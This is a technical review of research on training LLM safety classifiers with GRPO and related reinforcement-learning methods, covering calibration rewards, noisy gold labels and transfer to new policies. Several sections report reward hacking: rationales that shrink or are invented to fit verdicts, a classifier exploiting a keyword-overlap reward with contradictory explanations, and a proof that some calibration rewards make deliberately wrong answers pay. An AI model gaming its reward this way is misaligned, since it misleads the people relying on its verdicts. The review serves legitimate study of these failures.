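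On OpenAI Moderation, ECE fell from 12.2 to 8.7 points for the 1.7B model, from 11.0 to 7.1 for the 4B model and from 10.7 to 7.1 for the 8B model. Accuracy stayed within a point of ordinary GRPO's. On XSTest, the 8B model reached 88.7 percent accuracy with an ECE of 6.4 points, slightly better than SFT on both measures.

The choice of targets limits how far ECE can fall. Suppose the model is right on a fraction *a* of inputs that look alike to it. The loss is lowest when its confidence equals the average target, *a* + 0.5(1 − *a*) = (1 + *a*)/2. At 88 percent accuracy, that is 94 percent confidence, so half of the overconfidence remains even if training works perfectly. Using the gold label as the target would remove this bias. If the model learned the average gold-label target, the verdict would rarely contradict the rationale, because that average stays above 0.5 wherever the rationale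 is right more often than not.

The method adds no computation when the classifier is used, but it requires changes to the training code and another setting to tune. Isotonic regression on ordinary GRPO models did better on OpenAI Moderation at all three model sizes. Combining the two methods lowered ECE to between 2.8 and 3.8 points. A team that already has a GRPO classifier would do well to try isotonic regression before retraining.

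### Rewarding a written confidence

The model can also write its confidence as a number after the verdict. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method called RLCR, which rewards this number together with the answer:

R = z − (c − z)²

Here z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. If the model is right with probability p, its average reward is highest when c = p, and that maximum is p². The average reward is therefore greatest when the model is right as often as possible and its stated confidence matches its true chance of being right.

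Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that if the reward gives the squared confidence term more weight than correctness, the model can gain by answering wrongly on purpose. With a weight of 2, an honest answer that is right 30 percent of the time receives an average reward of 0.3 − 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = −0.12, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence near zero receives about 0. A classifier with two verdicts has less room to do this because the opposite of its best guess is not certain to be wrong, but a classifier that must also name a category could pick an absurd one.

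Written confidence scores are also coarse. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that in practice they take only a handful of distinct values, and GRPO learns only from the values that appear in its rollouts. With so few values, it is hard to set a strict threshold. When Chegini and colleagues had QwQ-32B reason and then state its confidence, average recall at a 1 percent false-positive rate was 15.5 percent, and recall was zero on four of the nine safety test sets. Direct answers scored by token probability reached an average of 30.6 percent. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* proposes reading confidence from the model in a form that training can adjust directly, without sampling a number.

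Ma and colleagues argue that combining accuracy and calibration in a single reward makes the two goals interfere. They prove that, for an overconfident model, the weight change that best improves accuracy works against calibration, as long as the model is generally more confident when it is right. Their method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), computes one advantage for the reasoning and answer tokens and another for the confidence tokens. It rewards the first group for a right answer and the second for a stated confidence close to a target, which mixes the rollout's own result with the success rate of its group. If 6 of 8 rollouts are right and both parts of the target count equally, the target is 0.875 for a right rollout and 0.375 for a wrong one.

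On five mathematics benchmarks, the results for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model were:

| Training | Source of the confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | token probabilities | 60.4% | 24.8 points |
| GRPO | written number | 57.4% | 37.2 points |
| RLCR | written number | 56.5% | 13.9 points |
| DCPO | written number | 60.8% | 12.8 points |

DCPO roughly halved the expected calibration error (ECE) of ordinary GRPO without losing accuracy. RLCR was almost as well calibrated as DCPO but about 4 points less accurate. Most of that loss may come from asking the model to write a confidence score, since GRPO with a written confidence score was 3 points less accurate than GRPO without one.

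DCPO's confidence reward uses the absolute distance from the target, which, as Tan and colleagues point out, is not a proper scoring rule. As a result, in the example above, a model that could not distinguish its right rollouts from its wrong ones would earn the most reward by always stating 0.875, although it is right only 75 percent of the time.

Ma and colleagues tested DCPO on mathematics and code, so its effect on a safety classifier is unknown. It could, however, learn from groups in which every verdict is wrong, which give ordinary GRPO no training signal. Rollouts in such a group still earn different confidence rewards if they state different confidence scores, and the lowest score earns the most. The classifier could then learn to report low confidence on content that it always gets wrong, and the operator could send that content to a person.

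## How can the reward mislead the classifier?

A verdict that matches the gold label is only indirect evidence that the classifier judged the content well. The verdict can match even if the model guessed or its rationale is empty or invented. If the gold label is wrong, GRPO rewards the wrong verdict. Some of these problems are reward hacking, in which training raises the measured reward without making the model better at its task.

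### Rationales that shrink

When Liu, Lu and colleagues rewarded only the final label, their model's rationales shrank during training from about 250 words to fewer than 50. The shorter rationales were often a few empty phrases followed by "True" or "False". Performance also stopped improving early.

A correct verdict earns the same accuracy reward with a careful analysis or with none, so nothing in the reward preserves the rationale. Training could then favor short rationales. Ordinary GRPO divides by length, which reinforces short correct outputs more strongly per token. A long rationale also has more chances to break the format or reach the wrong verdict. Liu, Lu and colleagues normalized over whole outputs, as in GSPO, to reduce the length bias, but they report no comparison showing how much shrinkage this prevents.

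Short rationales can be fine, and GuardReasoner-Omni rewarded concise answers on purpose. The lost detail matters if a case takes several steps to work out, or if people read the rationale to check a decision or answer an appeal.

The same thing happened in *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection*, which trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on memes. The model reasons privately, then gives a label and a short explanation for the reader. The first version of the reward scored the label, format and explanation, but not the private reasoning. On Arabic memes, outputs became much shorter while the reward kept rising.

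The remedy was an extra reward for the length of the private reasoning. Reasoning above a minimum length gets the full reward and shorter reasoning gets less, so padding beyond the minimum adds nothing. Reasoning at two-thirds of the minimum scores 0.61, and an empty block scores about 0.01. The extra reward stopped the reasoning from shrinking and raised macro-F1 from 0.577 to 0.597 on the Arabic memes and from 0.79 to 0.80 on English ones. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller gain could easily be chance.

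### Rationales invented to fit the verdict

SFT before GRPO helps a model keep the structure of its rationales, but the content can still be wrong. Meta's models that started from SFT wrote tidy, plausible arguments for the label without basing them on the written policy. Such a rationale might cite a rule that the policy does not contain and still earn the full accuracy reward if the verdict matched the label.

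The classifier can settle on a verdict from its first impression of the post and then write a rationale to support it. This rationale justifies the classifier's own guess, since it cannot see the gold label. When the guess is right, GRPO reinforces the whole output, including the rationale. Na's finding that a guard model's internal confidence barely changes over the course of its rationale fits this account, although that model was not trained with GRPO.

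A falling count of factual errors can hide the problem. Liu, Lu and colleagues checked the rationales with Gemini 2.5 Pro and a model built to detect unsupported claims, and the measured error rate fell during training. They attribute most of the drop to the rationales getting shorter, which leaves fewer statements that could be wrong. If each statement has a 5 percent chance of being false, a rationale with ten statements has about a 40 percent chance of containing an error, while one with two statements has about a 10 percent chance, even though the model is equally accurate per statement.

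Counting errors per statement would avoid this problem. It would also make it easier to interpret another of Meta's comparisons, in which models that began with SFT made more factual errors than models trained with GRPO alone. If the SFT models also wrote more, some of their extra errors may come from making more statements.

### Does a reward for reasoning quality help?

Meta's remedy was to add the length and rubric rewards to the rewards for accuracy and format. The results for Qwen3-8B on the first moderation task, with intervals in brackets, were:

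| | Accuracy and format | The same, plus length | The same, plus length and rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.58 (0.47–0.68) | 0.61 (0.48–0.75) | 0.71 (0.59–0.83) |
| Precision | 0.43 (0.34–0.52) | 0.41 (0.30–0.54) | 0.54 (0.43–0.67) |
| F1 | 0.49 (0.41–0.58) | 0.49 (0.38–0.60) | 0.61 (0.51–0.71) |

Recall and precision both rose with the full reward, so the improvement did not come simply from flagging more or less often. The length reward alone left F1 at 0.49, which suggests that writing more did not by itself help this model. The length reward did seem to help Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.54.

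On all three measures, the interval for the full reward overlaps with the one for accuracy and format alone. If these are 95 percent intervals and the errors are independent, the 0.12 gain in F1 has a margin of error of about 0.13, so zero gain is just within the margin. A real effect is more likely than this suggests, because both models improved by similar amounts and, if all versions were tested on the same posts, comparing them post by post would probably give a narrower margin. On the third task, where the rubric labels came from human annotations, the rubric reward raised PRAUC by 4 percent.

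These results cover only the verdicts and don't show how many rationales became faithful to the written policy, which was the original problem. A judge model can also reward text that merely sounds careful, so a developer would need people to check a sample of the rationales.

### A keyword reward that contradictions could satisfy

A way to reward explanations with less compute is to count the words they share with a reference answer. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* reports that GuardAdvisor learned to exploit such a reward, which approached its maximum of 1 within the first six training steps.

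In one example, a user was looking for places that sell alcohol without checking ages. The classifier labeled the request harmless, then explained that it could enable underage drinking and that promoting such places would be harmful. The program gave this output a high reward despite the contradiction, because the label was the expected one. This system can pass the explanation to the main chatbot as advice, so a contradictory one could do real damage.

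The team replaced word counting with a judge model that gives a reward of 1 only if an output passes three checks:

- The output contains exactly one valid label.
- That label matches the gold label.
- The explanation fits both the label and the reference explanation.

The judge's rewards were lower and rose more slowly, which shows that they were harder to earn, but the team did not compare the test accuracy of models trained with each reward. A judge model also graded GuardAdvisor's final test, so a model that had learned to write what judge models rate highly might score well there too. Checking the labels with a program and asking people to grade some of the explanations would be a more independent test.

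### Lucky guesses

A model that flips a coin between "safe" and "unsafe" gets half its verdicts right. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, analyse how such guesses affect training. Let q be the probability that the model reasons its way to the right answer, and g the probability that it is right when it does not. Its overall success rate is

p = q + (1 − q)g

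For a hard mathematics problem with an open answer, g is close to zero, so nearly every correct rollout reflects some reasoning. With k equally likely options, g is 1/k. For a safety verdict, that gives:

| Reached by reasoning (q) | Correct, two verdicts | Share of those that reasoned | Correct, four options | Share of those that reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 33% | 40% | 50% |
| 50% | 75% | 67% | 63% | 80% |
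| 80% | 90% | 89% | 85% | 94% |

GRPO gives every correct rollout in a group the same advantage, however the model reached its answer. That advantage is √15 (about 3.87) when only one rollout in a group of 16 is correct, and 1 when half are. Wang and colleagues call the advantage given to correct guesses the "spurious advantage" and argue that it teaches the model to guess.

When there are only two verdicts, a group with exactly one correct rollout out of 16 is unlikely to come from random guessing, which would produce such a group about once in 4,000 times. It means that the model leans heavily towards the wrong verdict. The one rollout marked correct might be a careful reading, a stray sample, or a sign that the gold label is wrong, and its advantage would be 3.87 in each case.

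Ordinary guesses also do less harm than the argument implies. Suppose the model reasons correctly 40 percent of the time and otherwise flips a coin, so that 70 percent of rollouts are correct. Each correct rollout then gets an advantage of about +0.65 and each wrong one −1.53. Reasoned rollouts always get +0.65, but guesses are wrong half the time and average −0.44. Over many samples, GRPO still reinforces reasoning over guessing, although the noise from guesses slows learning.

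Learning a shortcut is more dangerous than guessing at random. If the model can label 85 percent of its training posts correctly by flagging every post that contains a slur, but only 80 percent by applying the written policy, GRPO will favor the shortcut. The training reward would rise, but the classifier would later wrongly flag posts that quote or condemn a slur.

### What the experiments on guessing cover

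Wang and colleagues propose a replacement called SignBalance, which gives no extra weight to a rare correct answer. Every correct rollout gets the same advantage, c, and every wrong one gets −c times the ratio of correct to wrong rollouts, so the advantages sum to zero.

A 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on about 7,500 mathematics problems averaged 38.5 percent with GRPO and 43.1 percent with SignBalance on four benchmarks whose answers come from a small set. On MATH-500, whose answers are open, it scored 56.6 percent with GRPO and 53.6 percent with SignBalance. SignBalance raised a 3-billion-parameter model's average score on eight mathematics benchmarks by about one point.

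DAPO's result casts doubt on the explanation for these gains. DAPO keeps GRPO's standard-deviation scaling, so it also gives a lone correct rollout in 16 an advantage of 3.87, yet it averaged 42.8 percent on the same four benchmarks. Most of the improvement therefore did not require removing the extra weight. One of the largest gains, from 65.6 to 71.9 percent on SAT-Math, probably represents four more correct answers, since every SAT-Math score in the comparison is a multiple of 1/64.

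The experiments tested mathematics and agents that search for answers to factual questions, but no yes-or-no or safety tasks. Random guessing would get 50 percent of safety verdicts right, but only about 1.5 percent of the mathematics training problems, by Wang and colleagues' figures. They count 56 percent of those problems as having answers from a limited set, but for most of these the set contains all the whole numbers from −10 to 10 or from −100 to 100.

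SignBalance might also work poorly for a competent classifier. If 15 of 16 rollouts are correct and it applies the ratio within each group, the wrong one gets −15c, a much larger penalty relative to the other rollouts' rewards than in an even split. Balancing over the whole batch would avoid this. The method's formula uses the counts within a group, but its description refers to the batch, so a developer would have to check the code to see which one it uses.

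A simpler remedy is to make the answer harder to guess. Requiring the right category does this for unsafe posts but not for safe ones, because "safe" is already the full answer. A developer could instead put two similar posts with opposite labels in one input, such as a threat and a news report that quotes it, and reward the output only if both verdicts are right. If the model hasn't learned that the labels differ, flipping a coin for each post would earn the reward 25 percent of the time. Neither remedy catches a rationale that reaches the right answer for the wrong reason. A person or a judge model still has to read the rationale to catch that.

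### When the gold label is wrong

Suppose that 15 of 16 rollouts correctly call a post safe, but the gold label is "unsafe". The program gives those 15 a reward of 0 and the mistaken one a reward of 1. Then

mean = 1/16 = 0.0625

standard deviation = √(1/16 × 15/16) = 0.242

advantage of the mistaken rollout = (1 − 0.0625) / 0.242 = +3.87

advantage of each correct rollout = (0 − 0.0625) / 0.242 = −0.26

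The mistaken rationale gets the largest push any rollout in a group of 16 can receive, although the group as a whole has about half the weight of an evenly split group.

If all 16 rollouts call the post safe, they all get a reward of 0 and the wrong label has no effect. When a model is right 99 percent of the time on a post, all 16 rollouts will be right 85 percent of the time. At an accuracy of 15 in 16, the chance is only 36 percent. GRPO therefore often protects a very reliable verdict from a wrong label, while SFT does not.

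Dropping the standard-deviation scaling would reduce the damage by cutting the weight of the group with the single mistake from 48 to 23 percent of the weight of an evenly split group. But correctly labelled groups with the same split would lose just as much weight, including those in which the model is almost always wrong and needs correction.

Random label errors slow training, and reverse it if more than half the labels are wrong. If a share e of otherwise similar posts is mislabeled, the correct and incorrect labels push the classifier in opposite directions, leaving 1 − 2e of the original push. That is 80 percent when 10 percent of the labels are wrong, and zero when half are. *Rate or Fate?*, a theoretical study of GRPO with unreliable checks, also finds a boundary at which training leaves the probabilities of the answers unchanged. Away from this boundary, one answer eventually dominates.

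This calculation applies separately to each kind of post. A dataset may have only 5 percent wrong labels overall, but if reviewers mislabel most posts that use a reclaimed slur, GRPO will train the classifier to repeat the error on those posts.

### How much do wrong labels hurt in practice?

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) disputes two 2025 studies that concluded RLVR tolerates wrong labels well. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and others trained a model entirely on labels they took to be wrong, and its MATH-500 accuracy came within 5 percent of that of a model trained on correct labels. Lv, Xie and others randomly reversed up to 40 percent of the rewards and still saw a large improvement.

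Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the supposedly wrong labels from the first experiment and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program had not matched equivalent answers written in different forms. Using GPT-5 Pro and manual checks, they removed 16 percent of the data and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the remaining 12,769 wrong labels. The model's accuracy was 8 to 10 percent lower than after training on correct labels, and no better than that of a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

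Their objection to the second result is that real checking programs do not make random errors. If a program reverses each reward independently, the errors vary between the rollouts for one input and tend to average out. Safety classifiers instead face wrong gold labels, which affect every rollout for an input in the same way each time it comes up in training.

The two sides disagree less about small amounts of noise. With 10 percent of labels wrong, accuracy in Zhu and Kang's experiments fell by only 1.5 percent. Zhu and Kang also tried five modified algorithms with half the labels wrong, including Dr. GRPO, DAPO and one designed for noisy rewards, which they gave the true error rate. None consistently beat ordinary GRPO, and all remained 3 to 7 percent below training on correct labels.

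Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of ordinary human mistakes. They took 600 examples from a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found and corrected errors in 372 of them (62 percent). Five models trained on the original examples were 6 to 12 percent less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones. These mistakes are more like errors in safety labels than artificial errors are, because many of them came from ambiguous language. But 62 percent is a very high error rate, and unlike a safety judgement, a database query returns a result that a program can compare.

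The wrong labels in the mathematics experiment also raised the training reward. They came from the Qwen model's own mistakes, so it could easily reproduce them. Its average reward was 149 percent higher than with correct labels, and its answers were shorter. A developer who uses a language model to label safety data, and then trains a related model on it, could see high training rewards for the same reason, even if the labels are wrong.

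### Why two verdicts make wrong labels worse

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, distinguish two kinds of wrong label. An inactive one is an answer that the model never gives, so every rollout gets 0 and the input is merely wasted. An active one is an answer that the model sometimes gives, and GRPO reinforces it. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 800 mathematics problems with each kind. The average scores on six benchmarks, compared with 24.8 before training, were:

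| Wrong labels | Inactive | Active | Active, with correction during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

With 10 percent of labels wrong, active errors reduced performance by 6 points more than inactive ones. With 90 percent wrong, active errors made the model worse than it was before training, while a model trained with inactive errors still improved by 11 points.

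A wrong safety label is nearly always active, because the classifier can give either verdict. It is harmless only when every rollout in the group disagrees with it. Results from mathematics therefore probably understate the danger for safety classifiers. The model in the table improved even with half its labels actively wrong, because the wrong answers differed from problem to problem while the correct methods applied across problems. A safety classifier could learn nothing from its labels if a random half of them were wrong.

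The last column shows Yang, Zhu and colleagues' proposed remedy. They noticed that early in training, the model's most common answer improved about equally on correctly and wrongly labelled problems. After a few passes through the data, their program replaces a label with the model's most common answer if that answer has been growing more common and was also the most common in earlier passes. With half the labels wrong, over 90 percent of the answers it selected were correct.

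This evidence does not carry over easily to a classifier with two verdicts. When most rollouts for a mathematics problem agree on one of thousands of possible answers, their agreement is good evidence that the answer is right. With only two verdicts, one always gets at least half the votes, so a majority is weaker evidence. A classifier with a growing bias towards "safe" would meet both conditions on many unsafe posts, and the program would replace correct labels with wrong ones.

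### Letting the classifier label its own data

The meme study tried a simpler version of this idea, with no human labels in the last stage of training. It took the best GRPO model and, for each task, selected 2,000 unlabelled memes on which five answers only partly agreed. The program then rewarded each rollout whose label matched the majority label among 16 rollouts.

On the Arabic task, which has four categories, macro-F1 rose from 0.597 to 0.612. The reported percentages imply that, out of 1,134 memes, the model recognised only about eight more in the three less common categories and about six fewer in the largest one.

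On the English task, where a meme is hateful or not, macro-F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.79. The small change hides a larger shift in the errors:

| English memes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful memes caught | 72.9% | 64.4% |
| Harmless memes flagged | 12.5% | 7.8% |

After the self-labelling, the model missed about 64 more hateful memes and raised about 59 fewer false alarms. By the bell-curve estimate used earlier for GuardAdvisor, the classes were 1.8 standard deviations apart both before and after. The self-labelling seems to have moved the threshold without changing how well the classifier tells hateful memes from the rest.

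Majority voting can produce such a shift. If the model calls an uncertain meme harmless in 10 of 16 rollouts, training makes "harmless" more likely for that meme and for others like it, so the majority is larger in the next vote. A majority is harder to reach with four categories, which may have slowed this process.

Besides the number of categories, the tasks differed in where their unlabelled memes came from. The Arabic memes came from the same kinds of source as the test memes, while the English ones came from datasets about misogyny, offensiveness and metaphor. With one training run per task, the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. A developer who tries self-labelling should at least compare false alarms and misses before and after, since the change barely affected F1.

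### When reviewers disagree

Some labels are disputed without being clearly wrong. Published agreement figures for safety data vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Reviewers agreed with about 84 percent of the existing labels they checked for Bluesky and 93 percent for DynaGuard. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, two reviewers checked 128 of GuardAdvisor's labels; one agreed with all of them and the other with all but one.

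The GuardAdvisor figures are probably too favorable for borderline content, because the two reviewers, both computer science students, checked existing labels instead of assigning new ones, and much of the dataset consists of clear cases such as trivia questions and requests for help with violence. The meme study measured how well humans agreed with language models about which propaganda techniques a meme uses. On about 150 memes, agreement was 0.77 on a chance-corrected scale with a maximum of 1.

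All these figures compare people with an existing label or with a model. A developer needs to know how often trained reviewers disagree with each other when they label the same posts independently, because that rate limits the accuracy a test can measure. If reviewers split evenly on 10 percent of posts, the gold labels for those posts are close to random, and even an ideal classifier would appear wrong on about 5 percent of the test set.

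Ordinary GRPO gives disputed posts full weight even if the reward reflects the reviewers' disagreement. Suppose three of five reviewers call a post unsafe, so an "unsafe" verdict earns 0.6 and a "safe" one 0.4. The standard-deviation scaling cancels the effect of the smaller gap, as it does with unequal penalties, so the post counts as much as one on which all five reviewers agree. Without the scaling, it would have a fifth of that weight. A developer who keeps the scaling can get the same effect by multiplying the disputed post's advantages by 0.2 afterwards.

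Collecting five labels for every post would be expensive. It is cheaper to get second opinions only on posts where most rollouts contradict the gold label. If the second reviewer agrees with the classifier's label, a third can settle the label or mark the post as disputed. The developer should also send a random sample of the other posts for review, because a classifier that has learned a consistent labelling mistake will repeat it, and its rollouts will match the wrong gold labels.

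## Do the gains carry over to new policies, languages and attacks?

A classifier that closely matches its gold labels may have learned only the rules behind those labels. Operators also need it to follow new rules, because rules differ between products and change over time. Hoover and colleagues give the example of Air Canada, which became legally responsible for refunds that a chatbot had mistakenly offered, a kind of harm that no standard list of categories covers. GRPO-trained classifiers have done well on some unfamiliar datasets, but there is little evidence that training with GRPO rather than SFT makes them better at following unfamiliar rules.

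### Reading the rules or remembering them

If every training example comes with the same list of prohibited categories, the classifier can ignore the list and memorise which content counts as unsafe. If the list varies so that the same post is safe under one policy and unsafe under another, the classifier has to take the policy into account to earn the reward reliably. Ideally, GRPO will then reinforce rationales that compare the content with the policy's rules, whatever they are.

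This argument depends on the training data as much as on the algorithm. In 2023, Inan and colleagues varied the rules and labels for Llama Guard, which they trained with SFT alone. *RePolicy* (2026) trains a guard for AI agents with SFT and then GRPO. It shuffles the rules' order and identifiers and adds irrelevant rules, so that the model cannot rely on a rule's name or position.

Hoover and colleagues tested DynaGuard on 543 conversations with rules they had kept out of training. The test policies were also longer, with a median of ten rules compared with four in training. DynaGuard's F1 on new rules differed by only 1.3 points with and without a rationale, so most of its ability to apply them did not depend on reasoning before the verdict.

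The most direct test is to give a classifier the same content under two sets of rules that require opposite verdicts. The main tests of RSafe and GSPR, two of the best-known GRPO classifiers, don't do this.

### RSafe: new categories that were mostly familiar

The *RSafe* team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 10,000 public examples, using GRPO without SFT. The prompt always listed the same 18 categories. The team then tested the model on WildGuardTest, a set of about 1,700 prompts from a source that it had kept out of training. In one version of the test, it replaced the 18 categories with WildGuardTest's own. The last two columns below are estimates from the reported accuracy and F1:

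| Classifier | F1 | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.772 | 65% | 4.1% |
| RSafe, own categories | 0.772 | 66% | 3.5% |
| RSafe, test set's categories | 0.823 | 76% | 6.5% |

With its own categories, RSafe only tied with Llama Guard 3. Its F1 rose by five points when it was given the test set's categories instead, but that may be because it flagged more prompts. By the bell-curve estimate used earlier for GuardAdvisor, the harmful and harmless prompts were 2.2 standard deviations apart with either set of categories. The gain is therefore not clear evidence that RSafe applies the categories it is given.

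The comparison doesn't include an SFT model trained on the same examples, with or without rationales. It also omits the untrained Qwen model given the test set's categories, and that model might have improved just as much.

The rules were not very new either. RSafe presents private information and false information as categories missing from training, but the 18 training categories include privacy and misinformation. One of its examples is a request for Superman's home address, which the gold label treats as a privacy violation but many operators would call a false alarm.

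RSafe's results on chatbot replies to XSTest prompts are better evidence of transfer, because its listed training data does not include XSTest. GRPO raised F1 on these replies from 0.374 to 0.816. Judging from the scores, the model caught about as many harmful replies as before and flagged far fewer harmless ones, so the gain came from more than a shift in threshold. The training data did include OR-Bench, another collection of harmless prompts that look harmful, which may have helped.

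### GSPR: better at naming the rule

Li and colleagues trained GSPR on about 49,000 examples with 19 lists of categories, containing 167 rules in total. For each example, they showed the model a sample of the rules that always included any rule the content violated, so leaving out other rules never turned an unsafe example into a safe one. The model had to read the list to name the category, but it could often tell whether the content was safe without reading it.

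The results fit this difference. These are the average accuracies of Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets that Li and colleagues kept out of training:

| Training | Verdict | Category |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 54.5% |
| SFT on the full training set | 91.8% | 62.2% |
| GRPO without a cold start | 91.0% | 56.1% |
| PPO without a cold start | 93.5% | 76.4% |
| Cold-start SFT only | 90.2% | 72.6% |
| Cold-start SFT, then GRPO | 92.8% | 79.7% |

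Li and colleagues compare SFT on the full training set with the last row and conclude that reinforcement learning is necessary. But the model in the last row had also learned from the cold start's rationales, while the full training set has only labels. Without those rationales, GRPO did slightly worse than SFT on both measures. A fairer control would give the cold-started model further SFT on the full training set, but Li and colleagues don't report one.

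Most of the six-point gain in verdict accuracy over the untrained model comes from HEx-PHI, a dataset that contains only violations, where a model can improve just by flagging more. OpenAI Moderation contains both kinds of prompt, and the reported scores imply these counts:

| Model | Caught, of 415 unsafe | Flagged, of 1,142 safe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 257 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | 377 | 284 |
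| Qwen2.5-7B, cold start and GRPO | 384 | 227 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 386 | 201 |
| Qwen3-8B, cold start and GRPO | 394 | 238 |

The cold start and GRPO together led to fewer errors of both kinds than SFT. But compared with the untrained Qwen2.5 model, most of the change is that the trained model flags more. Without any safety training, the newer Qwen3-8B did slightly better than the trained Qwen2.5 model. Over all four datasets, the full GSPR training raised Qwen3-8B's verdict accuracy only from 92.7 to 93.1 percent, and its category accuracy from 76.5 to 79.9 percent.

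Li and colleagues also report that training on more lists of rules improves accuracy on datasets whose rules the model had seen. Accuracy rose from 82.9 percent with two sources of training data to 84.4 percent with four and 85.7 percent with all of them. They describe all three models as trained without a cold start, but the 85.7 percent figure matches their cold-started model. In their main results, the model trained on all the sources without a cold start scores 82.3 percent. With that figure, accuracy would fall between four sources and all of them.

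The four test datasets were new to the classifier but covered familiar subjects, such as hate, violence and self-harm. Even so, when two students examined 80 of GSPR's mistakes on OpenAI Moderation, the most common problem was misreading the rules (20 mistakes), ahead of overcautious flags (17), rationales that contradicted the verdict (10) and invented facts (4).

The students also judged most of the rationales behind 80 correct verdicts to be valid. Li and colleagues report near-perfect agreement between the students, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, but the kappa calculated from the published counts is about 0.65.

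### SafeGuard-VL: the same images under different rules

In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (CVPR 2026), Piao, Yan and colleagues compared GRPO with SFT on the same training data. The SFT model, QwenGuard-7B, writes a rationale with its verdict, so this comparison comes closest to the control that RSafe and GSPR lack. Piao and colleagues don't say whether both models started from the same weights.

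| Test | Untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B | SFT (QwenGuard) | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard, the source of the training data | 57.1 | 84.6 | 71.8 |
| UnsafeBench, with OpenAI's content rules | 41.7 | 43.6 | 62.4 |
| SafeEditBench, with five sets of rules | 48.7 | 32.8 | 45.6 |

SFT did best on the familiar test, but GRPO did best on UnsafeBench by a wide margin. This is the strongest evidence from the three studies that GRPO transfers. Part of the gap may be due to format, because QwenGuard tends to write its usual safety report even when prompted for a one-letter answer.

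SafeEditBench is the hardest test of whether a model follows the written rules. It pairs unsafe images with edited versions that lack the harmful detail, and labels every image under five written policies, ranging from level 1, which allows everything, to level 5, which prohibits even an ordinary hug. The rules were new to the trained models, although the images came from LlavaGuard's test set. The GRPO model scored higher than the SFT model but lower than the untrained model, so GRPO training had slightly weakened the model's ability to follow new rules.

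Piao and colleagues also trained models on one level at a time. In each cell below, the first number is the score on the rules used in training and the second is the average on the other four levels:

| Rules used in training | Untrained | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 47 / 50 | 100 / 0 | 50 / 48 |
| Level 4 | 71 / 44 | 74 / 44 | 75 / 44 |
| Level 5 | 70 / 44 | 84 / 43 | 73 / 43 |

After SFT on level 1, where every label is "safe", the model called everything safe. The GRPO model did not, but it had hardly learned the training rules, since it scored 50 on level 1 and a model that had learned them would score 100. GRPO's objective does not explain why the model avoided the collapse, because always answering "safe" would also have earned the highest reward. After training on levels 4 and 5, the SFT and GRPO models both did about as well on the other rules as the untrained model.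 With only 62 pairs of images, small differences mean little.

Before GRPO, the full SafeGuard-VL model went through an SFT stage in which it learned to recognise harmful content by describing about 100,000 unsafe images, without classifying them. Most of its gain on UnsafeBench came from this stage, which raised its score from 41.7 to 67.0. GRPO, which rewarded the model for its verdicts, then raised the score to 72.2.

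### One-token SFT also transfers

Martin and Roger (2026) found in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* that plain SFT often carries over to new tasks, which weakens the case for GRPO. They trained Qwen3 models to give one-token verdicts on whether a user was seeking help with cybercrime. They then gave the models a different kind of text and asked whether an AI agent had done something dangerous that nobody had requested.

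The cybercrime training produced 75 percent of the improvement that training directly on agent transcripts did. Martin and Roger measured the improvement with AUC, the chance that a random dangerous transcript scores higher than a random harmless one. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so a general tendency to flag more could not have produced the gain. Rewording the question or changing the answers from "0" and "1" to "yes" and "no" made no difference. Training on less closely related tasks transferred less well to the agent transcripts.

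Training used only one-token answers, but it also helped when the model reasoned before answering. For the 8-billion-parameter model, AUC with reasoning rose from 0.84 to 0.94.

The same models sometimes ignored the prompt. Martin and Roger describe two forms of this failure:

- In "overflowing", the model applies a broader rule than the prompt states. After training on cybercrime, it also flagged chemical harms and misinformation when the question was only about cyberattacks.
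- In "sticking", the model keeps applying the old rule to familiar content. When the question changed to whether the user was French, it went on answering "yes" to harmful requests. Before training, it had answered correctly.

Both failures fit the concern about memorised rules, since a model that always sees the same question in training can ignore it. Further training on general instructions largely fixed them but slightly lowered accuracy. Mixing the two kinds of example diluted the classification training, because each verdict contributed one token to the loss and each general answer contributed about 4,000. Training on classification first preserved most of its benefit.

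Martin and Roger also trained a reasoning classifier with CISPO, a reinforcement-learning method that, like GRPO, compares rollouts within a group. It did about as well as the one-token SFT model when both reasoned before answering, and SFT followed by reinforcement learning did best. They tuned the reinforcement learning only lightly, so these results may understate how well it can work. They did not check whether the reinforcement-learning model was less prone to overflowing or sticking, which is the comparison most needed to judge whether the hope for GRPO is justified.

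### Rules that change after training

Alibaba designed the training data for *YuFeng-XGuard* to prevent this kind of memorising. A language model wrote rules that add a category or widen or narrow an existing one, and some of these rules reverse the original verdict. The released classifier learned from this data through SFT alone, so its results show what is possible without GRPO.

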